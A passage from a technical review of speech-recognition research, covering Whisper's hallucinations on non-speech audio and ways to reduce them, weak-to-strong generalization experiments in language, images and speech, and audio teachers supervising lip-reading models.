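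Other researchers adjust Whisper's internal signals while it runs. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple linear classifier could predict hallucinations from the encoder's output. Shifting the relevant features lowered large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. If the encoder's output already distinguishes the clips that lead to hallucinations, the decoder is failing to use that information. The same kind of correction should work for Distil-Whisper, since it has the same encoder as Whisper.

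*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* directly tests how often its method wrongly silences real speech, by counting the LibriSpeech recordings it rejects as containing no speech. *Calm-Whisper* has no direct test for this error.

### Training on non-speech audio

Developers can also add the missing non-speech examples back to the training data. Puvvada and colleagues added 300 hours of noise, music and other sounds to Canary's training data, and the model produced 26% less invented text. For the second version of Canary, Sekoyan and colleagues recovered 36,000 hours of non-speech clips that Granary's pipeline had filtered out and added them to the training data with empty transcripts. One reason they gave was that the model might otherwise inherit hallucinations from Whisper's labels.

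The clips that Granary's filter discarded became a source of correct examples, so the filter doesn't keep the problem out of this student's training, contrary to the third step of Zolkepli's argument. The Canary and Parakeet models in the parliamentary test were earlier versions, so their scores don't show how well this worked.

*Listen Like a Teacher* (Tripathi, Menon and colleagues, 2025) combines distillation with training on empty transcripts. The teacher model processes clean speech, and the student learns to produce similar internal signals from a noisy copy. About 1% of the training clips contain only noise and have empty transcripts.

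Zolkepli warns that silent examples alone can make a model skip real speech. Part of the evidence comes from Mesolitica's Malay version of turbo, which was trained on non-speech audio. It wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo. However, it transcribed only 41.1% of spoken test phrases correctly, compared with 68.0% for the original, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a speaker repeated a word or phrase.

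Some of this damage probably came from adapting Whisper to Malay, which badly hurt its accuracy in most other languages, since the test phrases are in 83 languages. Mesolitica's Malay version of large-v2 transcribed even fewer phrases correctly, 31.3%, although it still wrote words for 76.0% of the non-speech sounds. Losing accuracy in other languages can thus lower the score without making a model write words for fewer non-speech sounds.

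### Teaching the same phrases as speech

Zolkepli's remedy pairs silent clips with recordings in which someone actually says the phrases Whisper hallucinates. A model trained on both has to use the audio to determine whether "thanks for watching" belongs in the transcript.

Zolkepli first chose about 3,900 phrases that the merged lists recorded at least twice. Speech synthesizers then read them aloud in many voices, and a recognizer checked that each phrase was intelligible. This produced 22,845 training clips and 6,267 test clips. Zolkepli trained large-v3 in 33 different ways, each both with and without the spoken phrases. Both versions also trained on noise, music, Malay speech and repeated words.

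Adding the phrases reduced the number of words hallucinated on real non-speech recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved the transcription of spoken phrases in 32. The table shows two of the pairs, which differ in how many parameters training could change. The last column is the average character error rate in 58 languages.

| Version of large-v3 | Words on non-speech recordings | Spoken phrases correct | WER, LibriSpeech | Error rate, 58 languages |
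|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| 29 million parameters, without phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| 29 million parameters, with phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| 115 million parameters, without phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| 115 million parameters, with phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

Zolkepli selects the model in the last row as the best. It wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips, or one clip in 42, down from 61.9%. Oddly, it comes from one of the two pairs in which adding the phrases increased the words written over non-speech recordings. Its LibriSpeech error rate is also just above the 4.0% limit that the paper itself sets for a usable model. The smaller adjustment stays within the limit but still writes words for 61.1% of the non-speech recordings. (The original's 99.9% is partly a result of selection, because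 Zolkepli used large-v3's own failures to find these recordings.)

Every adjusted model did worse than the original across the 58 languages. The phrases reduced this damage, but any multilingual speech might have done the same. The phrases are the main source of speech in languages other than Malay, and they lower the share of silent clips from 77% to 47%. Replacing them with an equal number of ordinary sentences, in the same languages and synthetic voices, would show whether it matters that Whisper tends to invent these particular phrases.

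Zolkepli concludes that developers should repair the teacher. This could work directly for students that copy the teacher's parameters. It may change little for a student that gets only filtered labels, because the filter removes silent clips whether or not the teacher transcribes them correctly. That student would benefit only if developers also kept the silent clips, with the repaired teacher's empty transcripts.

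## What does speech show about weak-to-strong generalization that text and images do not?

Speech experiments show how a student can learn from a label that is only partly right, and how much the result depends on how training handles the wrong part. Most text and image experiments can't show this, because each label is a single answer. But very few speech experiments follow the full weak-to-strong protocol, which requires a weak supervisor, a stronger pretrained student and the same student trained on correct labels. The closest experiment, from October 2026, lacks a key measurement.

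### Small models supervising large ones

Burns and colleagues used language models of many sizes, built like GPT-4 but not yet trained as assistants. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. For each task, they trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also ran a smaller test with images. The table gives the performance gap recovered (PGR) with ordinary training.

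| Task | What the model predicts | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two answers, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, up to about 40% when the two models are close in size |
| Reward modeling | Which chatbot reply people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% |
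| Images, smaller student | The category of a picture | 57.8% |
| Images, larger student | The category of a picture | 41.5% |

The image test addresses a weakness of the language tasks. A large language model has probably read human answers to similar questions during pretraining, which may make its ability unusually easy to bring out. The image students were DINO networks, which had learned from pictures without category labels. Their supervisor, an older classifier called AlexNet, was right on 56.6% of pictures. The smaller student reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct ones. The larger student reached 64.2% and 74.9%, respectively.

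The larger image student was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of its performance gap (PGR). Chess showed the same pattern. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that PGR falls steadily as the supervisor drops further below the student's ceiling. On the language datasets, however, larger students recovered a larger share.

Some simple changes helped, though none worked on every task. On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped in chess, but made little difference on language tasks and none in reward modeling.

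The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

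### When supervisor and student make different mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the language experiments with 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
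| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Either the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels is right | 89.2% |

The trained student beat both the supervisor and its own earlier self. Burns and colleagues explain such gains as elicitation, meaning that the labels bring out an ability the student already has. Goel and colleagues argue that the supervisor also supplies some answers that the student would otherwise get wrong. They measure how alike two models are with

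similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them by chance, so the formula counts only agreement beyond that. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor, and the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. It weakened to −0.35 when Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, so dissimilarity has its own effect, but a much weaker one.

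Goel and colleagues then sorted the test questions by which model got them right. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model, a student trained on correct labels, was right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time. Those answers can't have come from the supervisor. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge from the supervisor. Some of that may be luck, because when a question has only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with the ceiling model is right whenever the ceiling model is wrong.

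If supervisors do add knowledge, the usual ceiling in the PGR formula is too low. The student recovered 46% of the gap to 86.3%, but only 33% of the gap to 89.2%. (Nobody could reach the second figure without knowing which model to trust on each question.)

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The same could be happening with speech recognizers, since so many of them train on Whisper's transcripts. If so, a developer may gain less from using one recognizer to supervise or check another.

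### The closest speech experiments

Kumar and colleagues come closest to following the protocol, using recordings of calls to banks. Their student joins a pretrained audio encoder to a language model with a billion parameters. They trained it on labels from seven recognizers and, for comparison, on human transcripts. One method trained the student to copy the labels, and the second used them to score the student's own attempts. The PGR figures below are for the second method and use its result with human transcripts, 10.8%, as the ceiling.

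| Source of labels | WER of the labels | Student copies | Labels as rewards | PGR, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 26.4% | 32.1% | 14.1% | 79% |
| Whisper small | 17.2% | 20.2% | 12.7% | 70% |
| Whisper medium | 16.6% | 18.1% | 12.6% | 69% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 14.6% | 17.2% | 12.2% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 12.5% | 14.3% | 11.8% | 39% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 12.4% | 15.0% | 11.8% | 37% |
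| Qwen3-ASR | 11.1% | 13.8% | 11.4% | Below 0% |

In speech, students trained to copy labels showed no weak-to-strong generalization with any source of labels, while students trained with rewards showed it with every source except Qwen3-ASR. On the language datasets, however, ordinary training was enough for students to beat their supervisors.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) was highest with the weakest teacher, Whisper tiny, the opposite of what happened in chess. Better labels still gave students lower word error rates, so Whisper tiny wasn't the best choice of teacher. The students' error rates varied by less than three points while the labels' varied by more than 15, so a worse teacher left a larger gap for its student to close.

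Much of the benefit came from inserting fewer invented or repeated words. With Whisper tiny's labels, the student that copied inserted 15.2 extra words per 100, and the one trained with rewards inserted 1.9. This difference accounts for 13 of the 18 points between them. The student trained with rewards also recognized words better, with 6.5 substitutions per 100 words compared with 12.0.

The main omission is each teacher's WER on the test calls. The label errors come from the training calls, so these PGR figures are approximate, and a difference of a point or less between student and labels means little. The experiment is also a looser match for weak-to-strong generalization for two other reasons. The student had already trained on 960 hours of correctly transcribed audiobooks, so the labels adapted an existing skill to bank calls. The student's two networks together are also about as large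 as Whisper large-v3, so only the smaller Whisper models are clearly weaker supervisors by size.

*Pseudo2Real* tests teacher and student on the same recordings of African-accented English. Training on plain pseudo-labels gave a PGR, calculated from the paper's figures, of 39% for Whisper tiny and 55% for Whisper small. But the teacher and student in those experiments are the same model, and in the experiments where their sizes differ, the teacher is larger.

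*Progressive unsupervised domain adaptation for ASR using ensemble models and multi-stage training* (2024) trained a chain of students on telephone calls. The first student learned from labels with a word error rate (WER) of 38.8%, and its own transcripts of the calls were much better than its teachers'. By the third student, the labels were no longer improving noticeably. A student trained only on correct labels had a WER of 27.4%. The larger of two student networks outperformed the smaller one only after the labels had improved, so extra capacity helped little when the labels were very bad.

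A speech version of the DINO test would be more informative than any of these. The student would be an encoder pretrained on audio alone, then trained on transcripts from a small recognizer. The protocol would also include testing both models on the same new recordings and separately training the same pretrained encoder on correct transcripts.

Such a test would also provide evidence about the role of pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call pretraining a prerequisite for a student to surpass a weak supervisor. In their theory, the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias. Whisper seems to be a counterexample, because Radford and colleagues trained it on web captions without pretraining it on untranscribed audio. But the captions came from many sources with different faults,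 whereas the theory concerns a single supervisor whose errors are all biased in the same direction.

### How a transcript differs from a yes-or-no answer

Unlike a wrong yes-or-no label, which has no correct part, a transcript with errors is still mostly correct. If each word has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, only 12% of 20-word transcripts have no errors, but 90% of the words are right.

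Rewards work so well on speech because a transcript is scored on many words. If the student rejects a wrong yes-or-no label in all four of its attempts, the attempts score the same and it learns nothing from that example. If it rejects one wrong word in a 20-word transcript all four times, the scores can still differ because of the other 19 words. Burns and colleagues list complicated generative tasks among those that future work should test. Transcription is one such task, and researchers can count its errors word by word.

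Kumar and colleagues found that a student trained to copy the teacher's transcripts reproduced nearly all of their wrong words. A student trained with rewards reproduced 68% of the wrong words in transcripts with a single error, but only 27% in those with 11 or more. The researchers attribute this drop to the student rarely making many of the teacher's mistakes in the same attempt. Before training, it produced a given wrong word in only 10% to 30% of its attempts. Another possibility is that the worst transcripts contain repetition loops and invented text, which are easy to reject, while an isolated error is more often a plausible mishearing.

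Kumar and colleagues trained for five passes through 54 hours of calls and appear to have counted copied words on those same calls, while Burns and colleagues measured agreement on new examples. Their results therefore don't show that speech students copy more than language students do.

Audio also contains evidence against a wrong transcript. If the speaker said "kitchen" and the transcript has "chicken", the sound of "kitchen" is still in the recording. Pictures contain such evidence too, but in speech the evidence for each word is in a short stretch of the recording, so a student model can reject one word and accept its neighbors. Reward modeling has the least evidence of this kind, because the text of two chatbot replies may not show which one a person preferred. That may be one reason for its low PGR, although Burns and colleagues leave the cause open.

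A speech student's knowledge of language can lead it to correct an error or to invent text, whereas a model that chooses between two answers cannot invent a third. Invented text also affects the measurements, since a few repetition loops can change the PGR even if the model recognizes words equally well.

Somebody can nearly always produce a correct transcript by listening, at least for clear speech in a language they know. Speech recognition is therefore a poor stand-in for future AI work that nobody can judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. But it is convenient for testing methods, because researchers can measure how well the student model does when trained on correct transcripts and see which errors it learned from flawed ones.

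Speech also has weak supervision from real people, which the original experiments lack. Burns and colleagues warn that a model trained on human data may become very good at predicting human errors, so using small models as supervisors could make the problem look easier than it is. They suggest testing with third graders as supervisors. Web captions and hurried classroom transcripts already provide a similar kind of supervision, and the results support the warning. Whisper learned to name speakers as captioners do, and the classroom model skipped whole passages as its transcribers had.

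### Audio recognizers that teach lip-readers

In some speech experiments, the teacher and student receive different signals. An audio recognizer transcribes a video's soundtrack, and a student model learns to produce that text from the speaker's lip movements. The teacher is usually much stronger because lips convey less information than audio. For example, "p", "b" and "m" look the same on the lips.

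Afouras, Chung and Zisserman (2019), in *ASR is all you need*, found that machine transcripts can replace human ones. On BBC programs, the lip-reading student had a word error rate of 58.2% with machine transcripts and 58.5% with human transcripts. On TED talks, the rates were 65.6% and 68.8%. The student with machine transcripts also learned to match the teacher's probabilities, which may account for its slightly lower error rates.

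*Auto-AVSR* (2023) used four recognizers to label 2,630 hours of video, then added 818 hours with existing transcripts. The test consists of TED talks.

| Recognizer that wrote the labels | Its own WER | Audio student | Lip-reading student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 1.8% | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| NVIDIA transducer | 3.3% | 1.0% | 19.1% |
| HuBERT | 6.9% | 1.1% | 19.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 11.2% | 1.1% | 19.1% |

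All four audio students beat the recognizers that labeled their data, and an audio-visual student trained on the NVIDIA labels did slightly better, with a WER of 0.9%. But an audio student trained without any machine labels had a WER of 1.5%, which was also lower than all four recognizers. The existing transcripts included TED talks, the source of the test, so most of the students' advantage over the recognizers comes from training on talks from that source.

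The machine labels mattered far more for lip-reading, where they lowered the word error rate from 33.0% to 19.1%. Using labels from the best recognizer or the worst made almost no difference. The video probably limits the lip-reading model more than the labels do, and the existing transcripts may have corrected some of the recognizers' recurring errors.

In quiet, the lip-reading students were far worse than their teachers. Noise could reverse the order, because it degrades the audio but not the video. *Auto-AVSR* tests its own students in noise, but not the four labelers. In the table, negative decibels mean that the noise is louder than the speech. At −7.5 decibels, the noise has between five and six times the power of the speech.

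| Noise | Level | Audio student | Audio-visual student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babble (many voices) | −7.5 dB | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| Pink noise | −7.5 dB | 56.8% | 16.2% |
| White noise (a steady hiss) | −2.5 dB | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| White noise | −7.5 dB | 88.9% | 24.2% |

Lip-reading alone should stay at about 19% throughout. It would beat the audio student in the last three rows. In the last row it would even beat the student that has both audio and video, which apparently can't completely ignore the useless sound. Babble does little harm because both students had trained with it. The labelers would probably also fail in loud white noise, in which case a lip-reading student would exceed its teacher. It would do so because it had learned from labels made in quiet and could still use the video, which the teacher lacked, not because it had corrected the teacher's errors.

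*Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Shi, Hsu and Mohamed, 2022) reports a similar benefit from video. The audio-visual model had an average word error rate of 5.8%, compared with 25.8% for an audio-based model, and neither model was trained on the other's output.

The most direct claim that a student exceeded its audio teacher comes from Afouras and colleagues, who say that the student in *Improving Audio-visual Speech Recognition Performance with Cross-modal Student-teacher Training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) did so by using video. They don't say at which noise levels. The teacher had trained on a large amount of audio, and the student learned from sound and video together. In noisy speech, the student got 21.3% of the speech sounds wrong, compared with 26.7% for the same network without a teacher. In unfamiliar acoustic conditions, the rates were 42.9% and 47.9%.

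A lip-reading model can learn more from a video teacher than from an audio one. *Advances and Challenges in Deep Lip Reading* (2021) describes such a case and attributes it to the difference between audio and video signals. In *AV-CPL*, Rouditchenko, Collobert and Likhomanenko (2023) use no outside teacher. Their audio-visual model repeatedly relabels its own videos, and its lip-reading improves.

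### Errors that feed on themselves in USR 2.0

*Pay Attention to CTC* (Haliassos, Mira and Petridis, 2026) describes how this kind of loop can go wrong in USR, a single model that can transcribe from sound, video or both. The teacher is a slowly moving average of the student. It labels intact sound and video together, and the student learns to reproduce those labels from masked sound, masked video or both.

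In the original USR, a decoder generated many of the labels one token at a time. On a long or noisy clip, an early mistake could cause errors in the rest of the label. The student then learned from the bad label, and because the teacher was a running average of the student, the teacher's next labels were worse.

USR 2.0 interrupts this chain. The teacher's CTC layer, which doesn't build on its own earlier words, transcribes the clip first. The teacher's decoder then predicts each token with the CTC text as context, so a bad prediction doesn't affect the next one. The student's decoder learns from both texts. In about half of the training steps, the teacher still generates text token by token, because the finished model has to work that way.

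The next table compares three ways of making the labels. The familiar test uses TED talks and the unfamiliar one uses YouTube clips, both with sound and video.

| Labels during training | WER, familiar | WER, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token only | 2.8% | 52.3% |
| Token by token, with CTC labels for the CTC layer | 2.9% | 40.1% |
| CTC text as context for the decoder | 3.2% | 24.2% |

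The method that performed best on familiar recordings was the worst on unfamiliar ones, by a factor of two. A developer who tested only on TED talks would have chosen it. Whisper generated the reference transcripts for the YouTube clips, so some of the measured errors may come from mistakes in those transcripts, but hardly enough to explain a difference of 28 points.

Haliassos and colleagues also added babble, which none of their models had trained with, to the TED talks. This version of USR 2.0 had human transcripts for only 30 hours of speech.

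| Input | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5.2% | 13.4% | 44.0% | 94.4% |
| Sound and video | 3.7% | 5.6% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

The same model has a WER of 36.2% from video alone, which is lower than its WER from audio alone when the babble is as loud as the speech. This doesn't show the model exceeding its teacher in the weak-to-strong sense, because the teacher had both the video and the audio without the added noise.
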